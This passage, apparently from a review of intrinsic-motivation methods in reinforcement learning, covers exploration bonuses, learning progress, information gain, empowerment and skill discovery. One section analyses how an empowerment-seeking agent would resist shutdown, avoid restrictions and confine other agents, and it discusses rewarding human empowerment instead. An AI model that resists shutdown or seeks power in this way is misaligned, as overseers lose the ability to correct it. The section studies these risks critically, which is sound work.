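A related group of methods rewards the agent for spreading its visits evenly over the possible states. Entropy measures this evenness. If d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, then

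H = −Σₛ d(s) log₂ d(s)

An agent that divides its time equally among four rooms has an entropy of 2 bits. If it spends 97 percent of its time in one room and 1 percent in each of the others, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. For images, nobody can list all the values of d(s), so practical methods judge how crowded an area is from distances. A typical reward is

r_int = log(1 + distance to the k-th nearest stored state)

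where the distance is between learned or random features of the images. The reward is large when the agent reaches a state with few others near it.

Kutscher and colleagues tested 20 methods in a simulated fly, including three of this kind, APT, Proto-RL and RE3. They point out that these rewards don't depend on whether the agent can predict or explain what it sees, and they cite experiments in which mice kept preferring highly variable stimuli after becoming familiar with them. This is also a weakness for an artificial agent, because a random display can keep earning reward if its pictures are far apart in the feature space.

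### Never Give Up and Agent57

With counts and RND, the bonus for a room shrinks as the agent keeps visiting it. The agent then gets little bonus for going back, even if the room leads to places it has never reached. Badia and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this by giving their agent, Never Give Up (NGU), a memory that starts empty in every game.

At each step the agent turns the image into features and compares them with the nearest features stored since the game began. The encoder that produces the features learns by guessing the agent's actions, as in ICM. The bonus is

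r_episodic = 1 / (√(Σ K) + c),  with K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

Here d is the distance to a stored state, d_m² is a running average of these squared distances, and c and ε are both 0.001. Each K lies between 0 and 1 and counts as a fraction of a visit. If the ten nearest stored states are identical to the current state, the sum is 10 and the bonus is about 0.3. If all ten are at the typical distance d_m, the sum is about 0.01 and the bonus is about 10.

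The agent then multiplies this bonus by a factor that ranges from 1 to 5 and rises with its RND error. Places it has not seen in earlier games therefore earn a larger bonus, while familiar rooms still earn one in every new game. In the maze with changing colours, the NGU agent followed each corridor to its end before turning back to try another. A version with random features instead of learned ones failed to explore, much as RND did.

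Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) warn in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus which never disappears can draw the agent away from the best policy for the task. NGU addresses this problem by learning 32 policies in one network, each with its own weight β on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 is trained only on the game score.

NGU averaged 10,400 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* after 35 billion frames, or about 18 years of play. R2D2, the learning algorithm NGU builds on, reached the same average with an ordinary RND bonus and about 2,300 with no bonus, so NGU's per-game memory made no visible difference there. The memory mattered much more in *Pitfall!*, where rewards are even rarer. NGU averaged 8,400 in that game, while R2D2 scored slightly below zero with or without RND.

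DeepMind's next version, Agent57, learned which of its policies to use at each stage of training instead of following a fixed schedule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) reports that Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, explores games without a curiosity reward. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, picks one, restores the saved game from that point and explores from there, adding any new places to the archive. Because it can return to a place immediately, it doesn't need a bonus to lead it back through rooms it already knows. In a second phase, a neural network learns to imitate the best route under random disturbances, so that it can play without restoring saved games.

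Go-Explore scored about 400,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more than any of the bonus methods, but it also used much more knowledge of the game. According to *TopoExplore* (2026), which reuses Go-Explore's settings, the strongest version divides the game into "cells" defined by the level, the room, the keys held and the player's approximate position, all read from the game's memory. When the program chooses where to return, it favours the highest level reached and gives a large weight to places where it might obtain another key. The designer no longer has to write a reward for exploring, but has to decide which differences between situations matter. The method also needs an environment that can restore an earlier state, which is usually impossible with a physical robot but can be done in a simulator.

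### Do the bonuses help in other games?

The scores from this period come from different learning algorithms and very different amounts of training. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested several bonuses with one algorithm, Rainbow, which combines improvements to DQN. They trained each agent on 200 million frames and used 60 Atari games. Their results are in the last row below.

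| Learning algorithm | Training frames | *Montezuma's Revenge* without a bonus | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 100 million | near 0 | 3,439 (pseudo-counts) |
| PPO | 1.97 billion | 2,497 | 8,152 (RND) |
| R2D2 | 35 billion | about 2,300 | 10,400 (RND); 10,400 (NGU) |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 780 | 5,199 (RND); 5,028 (pseudo-counts); 2,796 (ICM) |

Every bonus helped in this game, but with the same algorithm and training, RND was hardly better than the older pseudo-counts. Much of the apparent progress from 3,439 to 8,152 must therefore have come from better learning algorithms and more training.

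The gains mostly disappeared in other games. Taïga and colleagues found that the bonuses had no visible advantage over the ε-greedy rule in six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore. In one of them, *Gravitar*, ε-greedy scored 1,999 and the bonuses between 1,246 and 1,442. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much harm in others. Pseudo-counts raised the score in *Seaquest* from 16,045 to 27,028 but cut it in *Space Invaders* from 4,172 to 2,229. RND cut the score in *Chopper Command* from 12,578 to 2,675.

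The researchers had first tuned the weight β on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which might have favoured too much exploration. Retuning pseudo-counts and RND on five easier games didn't change the conclusion. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The most consistent gains came from NoisyNets, which adds adjustable random noise to the network's weights and gives no bonus.

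Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of an exploration bonus. It stores past experience and trains more often on the events it has learned least about, so it can learn effectively from a rare success without an extra reward for repeating it. Some of the games were considered hard only because DQN had failed at them.

Two points favour the bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that it tested RND's bonus without the other techniques in the original RND paper, some of which were critical to RND's score. An agent can also keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm by separating exploration from play, as NGU does. With a single policy, NGU scored −9.4 in *Pong*, where R2D2 scores about 21, but with 32 policies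 it scored 19.6. It beat the human score in 51 of the 57 games.

NGU's results still don't overturn the main finding. Its median score across the 57 games was lower than R2D2's without any bonus, and in *Beam Rider* it scored 68,700 against 111,100 for the version of R2D2 it was built on. Results were also mixed in 2016, when Bellemare and colleagues compared A3C with and without pseudo-counts on 60 games. The bonus enabled A3C to learn in some games where it had learned nothing, but plain A3C had the best score in 26 games and the version with the bonus in 24.

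### Hard-exploration tests in 2025 and 2026

Agents passed the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018, and researchers now use the game to study other questions, such as how quickly an agent starts to explore. Hou and colleagues report that an agent with their bonus for learning progress reached a useful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Their reconstruction of NGU had scored nothing after 50 million steps, but that is less than one percent of the training the original received.

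*JAXtari* (2026) provides a faster version of the Atari games that researchers can alter, for example by removing the enemies from *Montezuma's Revenge* or lighting its dark rooms. Researchers can then test whether an agent has learned to explore or has only learned one fixed map.

A high score in the original game can also come from exploiting a bug. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a previously undocumented one that a search program found in the room with the torch. If the player jumps from a rope and touches the platform where a skull patrols, the game takes away a key and awards points. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so the player can repeat this and collect points indefinitely. The researchers had to add a check that discards any copy of the game caught in the loop.

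Smaller environments remain difficult for simple agents. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Quadros, Silva and Alves, 2025) uses an 8-by-8 grid where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with no reward until the end. A standard algorithm learned nothing. With a novelty bonus, one run typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8, one between 0.2 and 0.4, and one stayed near zero. The researchers then added a second reward based on a language model's rating of how much each new state would help the agent reach its goal. With both rewards, two runs scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third stayed near zero. Quadros and colleagues consider the combination a clear improvement, but the best run used only the novelty bonus, and three runs of each are too few to establish that. The added reward is also not intrinsic in the sense used here,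 because the language model receives a description of the task.

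## Rewarding learning progress and information gain

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy for the noisy TV problem is to reward an agent for reducing its model's error. The agent stops earning reward from the lamp once its model can predict it, and it gets no lasting reward from tossing the coin, because practice doesn't improve its predictions. It earns the most reward by finding something its model can still learn. Measuring the improvement is the hard part. The agent can read off an error after every step, but to know that its model has improved, it has to compare the model with an earlier version.

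*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes how the 1991 program trained an extra network to predict how much the world model would change in the long run, and rewarded the controller in proportion to that change. Random events pushed the world model back and forth with little lasting effect, so the extra network learned to predict little change from them. Schmidhuber found that, in a test environment with some randomness, the system could outperform earlier ones that collected training examples by methods such as random search.

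### Compression progress

The 2008 paper also gives the idea its most general form. A model that predicts well can store data in few bits, because it only needs to record what it got wrong. Let h be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and C(p, h) the number of bits that a compressor p needs to store it. When learning turns p_old into p_new, the agent receives

r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

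A record of 1,000 lamp readings that alternate between on and off takes 1,000 bits to store, one per reading, until the compressor finds the pattern. If it can then store the record in 50 bits, the agent receives a reward of 950, and nothing more from that pattern afterwards. An agent that sits in the dark receives almost no reward because its observations already take up little space. White noise takes up a lot of space, but it gives no reward because no compressor can shrink it.

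The old and new compressors have to be compared on the same history. Otherwise an agent could appear to improve by walking into a dark room, where new observations are easier to compress. But testing each new compressor on a whole lifetime of data is slow, and the reward may arrive long after the action that made the discovery possible. Schmidhuber acknowledges that this delay makes it hard for the controller to learn which actions to repeat. Traditional reinforcement learning algorithms are also not guaranteed to find the best behaviour when the reward shrinks with learning.

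The reward depends heavily on the agent's compressor. A simple statistical learner can predict the digits of π no better than chance, although a short program generates them all. An agent with such a learner would get as little reward from the digits as from noise, but an agent that could search for programs might earn a large reward by finding that one.

In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) reduces the theory to four ingredients: a model, an algorithm that improves it, a reward for the improvement, and a separate reinforcement learner that maximises this reward. Schmidhuber uses the theory to explain art, science and humour as well as exploration. For example, Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that compresses a vast number of observations of falling objects. These explanations are informal, and the designer must still choose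 the model and both learning algorithms.

### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built a version that could run on a robot, called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC). They started from a flaw in earlier measures of progress, which compared the robot's latest errors with those just before, even if it had changed activity in between. Suppose a robot's average error is 5 when it grips objects and 1 when it looks at a wall. Turning from the objects to the wall lowers its error by 4, so it gets a reward without learning anything. Such a robot may end up concentrating on sudden switches between activities.

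IAC therefore compares errors only within the same kind of situation, and it has to discover the kinds for itself. It works in the robot's sensorimotor space, which contains every combination of sensor readings and action settings:

1. The robot stores each experience as its sensor readings, the action it took and the readings that followed.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds about 250 of them, the program splits it in two. It chooses the sensor or action setting, and the cutting point, that leave the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
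3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from the experiences in that region.
4. After every action, the program adds the squared prediction error to a list for the region in which the action fell.
5. The program compares the region's average error over roughly the last 25 entries, ē(t), with the same average 15 entries earlier. Learning progress is ē(t − 15) − ē(t).
6. The robot considers a set of possible actions and takes the one whose region has the highest learning progress. Some of the time, typically in 35 percent of steps, it acts at random instead.

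The robot looks only one step ahead. Oudeyer and colleagues left out the usual maximisation of long-term return to isolate the effect of the progress measure.

Their first test used a simulated robot with two wheels and a sound generator, and a toy that reacted to the pitch of the sound. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. In one range of pitches the toy moved at random. In another it jumped to the robot, which made the distance easy to predict, and in a third it stood still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. After 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump, and later on those that made it stand still. It rarely chose the pitches that made the toy move at random.

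Over 100 repetitions, IAC learned the effects of driving about 2.6 times faster than random action. In a typical run, though, random action was ahead for the first 3,000 steps, because IAC was still trying the easy pitches while random action spent a third of its time on the useful ones.

Measuring progress causes part of the delay, because the two averages in step 5 need about 40 errors in total. In a region where nothing can be learned, the true progress is zero, but the estimate will still vary by about a fifth of the spread of a single error if the errors are independent. A robot that always picks the highest estimate will sometimes pick one of these regions by accident. Averaging over more errors would reduce these mistakes, but the robot would take longer to notice that it had stopped learning.

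### The playground experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a chosen strength and angle, and crouch to bite at a chosen depth. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had to predict what these sensors would read after each action. At the start it had no information about which actions affected which toys, and random actions rarely affected the mouth and movement sensors.

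In the run that the paper describes in detail, the robot went through the following stages:

1. It acted at random.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
4. It bashed in all directions.
5. It looked around the edges of one toy, which moved in and out of view.
6. It bit the toy that it could bite.
7. It bashed the toy that it could bash, while looking at it.

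A run on the real robot took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the playground on them and ran IAC 200 times in the model. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and of repeated successful bashing in 78 percent. In 34 percent of runs, it started with looking and then went from aimless to successful attempts at both skills. In most runs, it made that progress in both skills, whether or not it started with looking.

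The reward doesn't refer to toys, biting or bashing, so the robot learned both skills without a reward for either. The designers still influenced the learning by supplying biting and bashing as ready-made movements, giving the robot a sensor for each result, and making sure that every toy came to rest before the next action. The order of the stages also largely follows from the controls, because looking has two adjustable settings, biting three and bashing four, and a predictor usually needs more examples when there are more settings. Later systems measure progress on goals that the robot sets itself, instead of on predictions.

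### Do people follow learning progress?

Oudeyer and colleagues compare the mixture of common stages and individual variation with infant development, in which most babies sit before they crawl but some do the reverse. Many other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, so the resemblance is only suggestive. Schmidhuber gives anecdotal evidence that he saw himself grin in the mirror each time his juggling improved. He also proposes a proper test in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and rate how rewarding this was. The ratings should peak when the predictions improve fastest and fall to zero when the predictions stop improving.

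Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) ran a related experiment with adults in *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. Participants chose freely among four guessing games of different difficulty, including a random one that was impossible to learn. The models that best matched their choices used both learning progress and the recent rate of correct answers. In *Infants Tailor Their Attention to Maximize Learning*, Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) showed eight-month-olds sequences of shapes, some with more predictable locations than others. How long the infants stayed with a sequence depended partly on how much an ideal learner would still be learning from it.

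People therefore seem to be sensitive to something like learning progress from an early age. The adults also considered how well they were doing, which IAC leaves out, so progress alone doesn't explain what people choose to learn.

### Information gain

Learning progress looks at the model's predictions. Information gain looks at the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent has a probability distribution p(θ) over the unknown facts θ that govern its world, and an observation changes it to p(θ | o). The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones:

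r_int = ∫ p(θ | o) · ln [p(θ | o) / p(θ)] dθ

Information gain is zero when an observation leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged, and it grows with the size of the change. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Schmidhuber and colleagues used it as a reward in 1995. Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti later called it Bayesian surprise and found that it explained some patterns in human gaze better than certain earlier measures did.

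Take a coin of unknown bias, and let θ be its probability of heads. If the agent considers every value equally likely, p(θ) = 1 between 0 and 1. After one head, Bayes' rule gives p(θ | heads) = 2θ, and the reward is

∫ 2θ · ln(2θ) dθ = ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.193 nats

A tail gives the same gain by symmetry. The second toss yields 0.072 nats if it is another head and 0.265 if it is a tail. An unexpected result can therefore yield more than the first toss, but heads is now twice as likely as tails, so the average gain is only 0.137. After 100 tosses, the average gain falls to about 0.005.

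The same calculation separates what the agent can learn from what it can't. Before the first toss, the agent gives heads and tails equal odds, so its average surprise will be ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If it knew the bias, its surprise would still average 0.5 nats over all the possible biases, because most biased coins are unpredictable too. The difference is again 0.193. In general,

expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

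where H is entropy and each value of θ makes its own prediction. This version needs no update of beliefs, so an agent can evaluate an action before taking it.

Caron and colleagues prove that the information gain bonus fades to zero as data accumulates, if the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. An agent that adds the bonus to a task reward therefore ends up with the same values as one with only the task reward. The bonus can fade very slowly. For one standard kind of model, the proven rate is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of dimensions of the states and actions, and α the smoothness of the world's behaviour. Halving this figure takes 16 times as much data when d/α is 2, and 4,096 times as much when d/α is 10.

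Information gain also rewards an agent for learning facts it has no use for. In a room with a thousand unfamiliar coins, the first toss of each coin earns the agent 0.193 nats, even if none of the coins matters for anything it will ever do.

### Approximating it with neural networks

For a large neural network, θ is the set of all its weights, and nobody can calculate exact beliefs over millions of them. In 2016, Rein Houthooft and colleagues introduced the best-known approximation, Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME). The network keeps a simplified probability distribution over its weights and updates it after new observations, and the agent's reward is the divergence between the old and new distributions. Caron and colleagues point out that these updates require a lot of computation and that the agent learns the value of an action only after taking it.

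Ensemble disagreement avoids both problems. The designer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treats each one as a possible value of θ. If one network assigns probability 1 to an action leading left and another assigns probability 1 to it leading right, their average prediction is even odds, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each prediction alone has an entropy of zero, so the expected gain is 0.693 nats. If both networks predict even odds, the expected gain is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0, so the agent has no incentive to explore an outcome that both networks predict is random.

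Caron and colleagues combined this reward with planning. Their agent uses the ensemble to simulate sequences of future steps, adds up the expected information gain along them and trains its policy on the simulated experience. They tested it on the car-in-a-valley task that Hou and colleagues also used, adding noise to the car's movements and giving the agent 1,000 steps. The car reached the top in 17 of 20 runs when the noise was the same everywhere and in 18 of 20 when some places were noisier than others. With a reward for total uncertainty, which includes the noise, the same planner succeeded in 10 and 8 runs, respectively.

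Planning was essential to this result. With uniform noise, an agent that received the information gain bonus only after each real step never reached the top. Planning without the bonus added little in a set of mazes. Gaussian processes, which calculate uncertainty much more exactly than an ensemble, performed only slightly better on a chain of 50 states.

### The epistemic term in active inference

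Active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, arrives at information gain from a different starting point. It holds that organisms act to keep their long-term surprise low. An agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy G, which Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, write as three terms:

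G = − E[ln p(o | C)] − E[D(q(s | o) ‖ q(s))] − E[D(q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ))]

Here E is an average over the plan's possible outcomes, q stands for the agent's beliefs, and D is the same divergence as before. The first term favours observations o that fit the agent's preferences C. The second, salience, is the expected information gain about the hidden state s, and the third, novelty, is the expected information gain about how the world works. For example, opening a fridge to check for milk has salience, while leaving the door open to find out how fast the milk spoils has novelty. Salience and novelty together make up the theory's epistemic value, and VIME and ensembles approximate novelty.

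An agent that aims to avoid surprise still has reason to explore, because it can accept surprise now to predict better later. If it simply minimised surprise at each moment, it could stay in a dark room for ever. Friston and colleagues reply that organisms have built-in expectations about the conditions they live in, which a dark room would violate. In the formula these expectations belong to C, so whoever builds an artificial agent has to supply them, much as a designer supplies a reward.

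Furutanpey and Dustdar remove the preferences, keep novelty, and add a penalty for actions whose outcomes are random. Their agent, PRIME, is model-free in that it never learns to predict the next state. They tested it on two 10-by-10 grids. In one, it could catch butterflies that moved at random, and in the other it had to find the exit of a maze. No agent in the table received a reward for catching butterflies or finding the exit. The maze column gives the best success rate over 20 consecutive episodes.

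| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL (reward for avoiding surprise) | 2.71 | 1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |

PRIME did reasonably well on both grids with the same settings, but so did RND, which is much simpler. PRIME's planned estimate of information gain failed. It relied on disagreement among five networks that estimated future rewards, but because they learned from shared targets, they became almost identical, with a disagreement of about 10⁻⁷. PRIME's novelty reward came almost entirely from a count of earlier visits, so the experiment is better evidence for combining counts with a penalty for noise than for a new way to measure information gain. PRIME's success rate in the maze fell to 4 percent by the end of training, as the theory predicts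 for an agent that has nothing left to learn there and no preference for the exit.

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, used active inference in a more demanding simulation, where a robot with wheels and an arm learned to follow commands such as "push left blue pole". It trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands and carried out the other 120 with a success rate of 85 percent. Robots without the curiosity reward did much worse. Simple skills again came first, with the robot learning to watch an object, then approach it, then touch its top, and finally push it.

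However, curiosity was only part of the training. The robot was also rewarded for obeying the command and for varied movement, and a tutor's voice named any goal the robot reached, even by accident. Success on untrained commands also depended on vocabulary size, and fell to 25 percent with four verbs, four colours and three objects.

### In-context learning as a source of curiosity

All these methods have to keep retraining a model in order to measure its improvement. A large sequence model may offer a shortcut, because its predictions can improve as it reads more of an episode, without any change to its weights. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) uses this ability to calculate a reward. A model ρ first trains on many environments of the same general kind. Once an episode is over, the program hides one observation s_t and checks how much worse ρ predicts everything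 that came later:

r_t = Σ [ln ρ(later observation | full history) − ln ρ(later observation | history without s_t)]

An observation that reveals how the environment works improves many later predictions and earns a large reward. A burst of static improves none.

The researchers prove that this reward differs from information gain in some environments. For example, seeing that it is in a kitchen helps an agent predict its next camera image, so the formula rewards the agent even if it has learned nothing general about kitchens. They also show that every other reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions is biased in some cases. But when each outcome depends only on the agent's latest action and a fixed unknown, as in a series of separate laboratory experiments, the reward never exceeds the true information gain on average and approaches it as episodes get longer.

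The tests all had this simpler structure. In one, the agent had to learn an unknown function from measurements that were noisy in some areas and clean in others. Agents with the new reward learned to measure in the clean areas and did as well as agents trained directly on the final test score. Agents rewarded for surprise went to the noisy areas and did worse than random. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, rewarding surprise worked about as well as the new reward until the researchers added a colour that scrambled the feedback, after which it again did worse than random.

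The sequence model reduces the computation needed to measure progress, but it needs extensive training beforehand. The designer has to supply a family of environments similar to the one the agent will explore, and that choice determines what the model can identify as learnable. The model also trained on episodes of random actions, so its predictions may become less reliable when a curious agent behaves differently. The reward is also harder to use for an agent that learns continuously over one long life, because the model can process only a limited amount of history and the program has to wait for later observations before it can calculate the reward for an earlier one.

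## Rewarding control, new skills and self-set goals

An agent rewarded for information gain will learn the biases of a thousand coins even if that knowledge is useless. Competence-based rewards depend instead on what the agent can do, for example how strongly its actions affect what it senses, or how fast it is improving at goals it has set itself.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), wanted a measure that designers would not have to rewrite for every new system. They treat the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, and receives it through its own sensors n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that can get through:

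E = max I(A; S′),  with I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and H is entropy in bits. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does.

Suppose an agent can switch a lamp on or off. If it does each half the time, H(S′) is 1 bit, and knowing the action removes all the uncertainty, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Suppose instead that it can only toss a coin, with its left or right hand, and sees only the coin. H(S′) is again 1 bit, but knowing which hand it used doesn't help to predict the result, so its empowerment is zero. Noise therefore adds nothing to the reward. Controlling the lamp still earns 1 bit after a million presses, whereas a curiosity reward would fade after the first few.

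In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues place an agent on a square grid, where it can stay put or move in one of four directions. The agent senses its own position and nothing is random, so its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. Away from the walls, it can reach five cells in one step, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves are blocked, so it can reach only three cells and has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will leave the corner. Empowerment is higher when calculated over more steps. Away from the walls, the agent can reach 13 cells in two steps (3.70 bits) and 61 in five (5.93 bits).

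Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. A fixed box blocked some paths, and five-step empowerment near it fell to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells. If the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 reachable combinations of the agent's position and the box's. If the agent couldn't sense the box, a pushable box made no difference to empowerment. The formula has no term for boxes, but the designer's choice of sensors still determines which kinds of control count toward empowerment.

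### Staircases, bridges and lava

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) tested what an agent would build if it chose actions to maximize its empowerment. Their simulated world resembles the computer game *Minecraft*, and the agent has 12 actions, which include moving, picking up a block and putting one down. Calculating its 15-step empowerment exactly would require checking about 15 quadrillion action sequences, so the agent estimates it instead. For the state that would follow each possible action, it tries 1,000 random sequences in a model of the world and counts the different locations where it ends up. It then takes the action with the highest count.

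Three agents with different bodies started in identical worlds three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lower five layers. After 1,000 turns, the agent that could climb had usually dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. The agent that could fly had dug out and destroyed much of the earth, since blocks only got in its way. The agent that could do neither usually left the ground alone, because it couldn't climb out of a hole. Its empowerment still included the places it could have reached by digging, since empowerment counts options even if the agent never uses them.

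Salge and colleagues then added lava that killed the agent on contact. They set no penalty for dying, but a dead agent's actions have no effect, so death reduces its empowerment to zero. In a world divided by a stream of lava, the agent usually placed a block over the stream and crossed to the larger side. When lava spread across the whole surface, the agent built a small island, dug a sealed cave or held the lava back with a dam and a trench. It never died in about 50 trials.

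One formula produced behaviour that would otherwise have needed separate rewards for building bridges, digging shelters and avoiding lava. But the researchers gave the agent an exact model of its world, so it did not have to learn from experience that lava was deadly. They also counted only the agent's location, so the formula rewarded only mobility.

An agent rewarded for control may never start exploring if it has to learn its own model. In such a model, an untried action looks much like one with a random result, and both appear to offer little control. Mantiuk and colleagues tested this in a grid with walls, lava and slippery ice. Their simplest empowered agent never died, but it never left its starting state. An agent rewarded for information gain found the most new states but often slid off the ice into the lava. An agent given the sum of both rewards explored most of the grid and died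 less often for each state it discovered. In further tests with an agent that learned from images, empowerment worked better in unpredictable environments, while novelty and information gain worked better in predictable ones.

### The agent's control and the human's

Switching an agent off removes its influence as completely as falling into lava does. If its model includes the off switch and it looks far enough ahead, an agent rewarded only for empowerment will prefer situations in which nobody presses the switch. A rule that bars it from part of a building lowers its empowerment just as a wall does. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't know what to do should "choose actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control". This rule of thumb, which they draw from people and animals, is alarming as an instruction to a capable machine.

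The concern is not limited to empowerment. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, so an agent may seek control as a means to something else, whereas an agent rewarded for empowerment seeks control as its whole aim. Other people can also reduce that control. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013) found that an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it can't predict. In that simulation, the agent only avoided collisions, but the same reward would also favour confining the other agent if it could. So far the concern about shutdown is inferred from the formula, since none of these simulated agents had an off switch to protect. A task reward could also outweigh the incentive to avoid being switched off, and a planning horizon too short to include being switched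 off could remove it.

One response is to reward an assistant for a person's empowerment instead of its own. The formula stays the same, but A now stands for the person's actions and S′ for what the person later senses. Suppose a person standing between two crates can only stay put or move in two directions. If a robot clears the crates away, the person can move in all four directions, and their one-step empowerment rises from 1.58 to 2.32 bits. The robot gets this reward without guessing where the person wants to go. It also has a reason to leave a working off switch within reach, because the switch gives the person one more thing to control.

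There is some evidence that this helps. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues found that an assistant with this kind of reward helped people land a simulated spacecraft. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Evan Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to a programming assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice. In a study, 18 people preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time, and it made 38 percent fewer suggestions.

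*When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), by Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner, shows that in grid worlds an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment could greatly reduce a second person's influence and rewards. Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment reduced the harm, but left its own user worse off. Even when only one person is involved, that person may want fewer options, as when someone asks an assistant to hide their cigarettes. The designer also has to decide whose empowerment counts and over how many steps, and these choices matter at least as much as the choice of sensors in the box experiment.

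### Learning skills without a task

An agent can also use whole behaviours as its messages. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, which goes by the initials DIAYN. A skill here is a policy with an extra input z, the skill's number, which stays fixed for a whole episode. The agent learns skills that an observer could tell apart from the states they visit:

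1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a skill z at random, with equal odds for every skill.
2. The policy chooses actions based on the current state and z.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state the agent visits and estimates the probability q(z | s) that the agent is using skill z.
4. The agent receives the reward r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing z in step 1.
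5. The discriminator learns to recognise the skills better, and the policy learns to earn more reward.

With six skills, p(z) is 1/6. The reward is zero if the discriminator gives every skill equal probability, and ln 6 ≈ 1.79 if it gives the correct skill a probability of 1. Subtracting ln p(z) usually keeps the reward from being negative, and it doesn't change which skills are easiest to recognise. If it weren't subtracted, the agent would do best by ending every episode as soon as possible.

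On average, this reward estimates the mutual information I(S; Z) between skills and states, which Eysenbach and colleagues interpret as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills. Both networks do better when skills are easy to recognise, which tends to make training more stable than in Schmidhuber's curiosity, where the controller is rewarded for the model's errors. The agent also receives a small bonus for acting randomly. A skill that moves at random must stay far from the others to remain recognisable, so the skills spread out.

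Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies. A two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, but not in a straight line. In several standard tasks, the agent learned at least one skill that solved the task without ever receiving the task's reward.

The researchers still used the task reward to find that skill. They then trained the best skill further on the same reward, and it improved faster than a policy that started from scratch. That comparison doesn't count the steps spent learning the skills, on the assumption that practice without a task is free or can be shared among many tasks. In a harder test, a separate controller chose a new skill every 100 steps to take the ant through five waypoints. It beat several standard methods, including VIME, and did better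 still when the researchers gave the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass. That restriction built in a hint that position matters for the task.

### Skills that hardly differ

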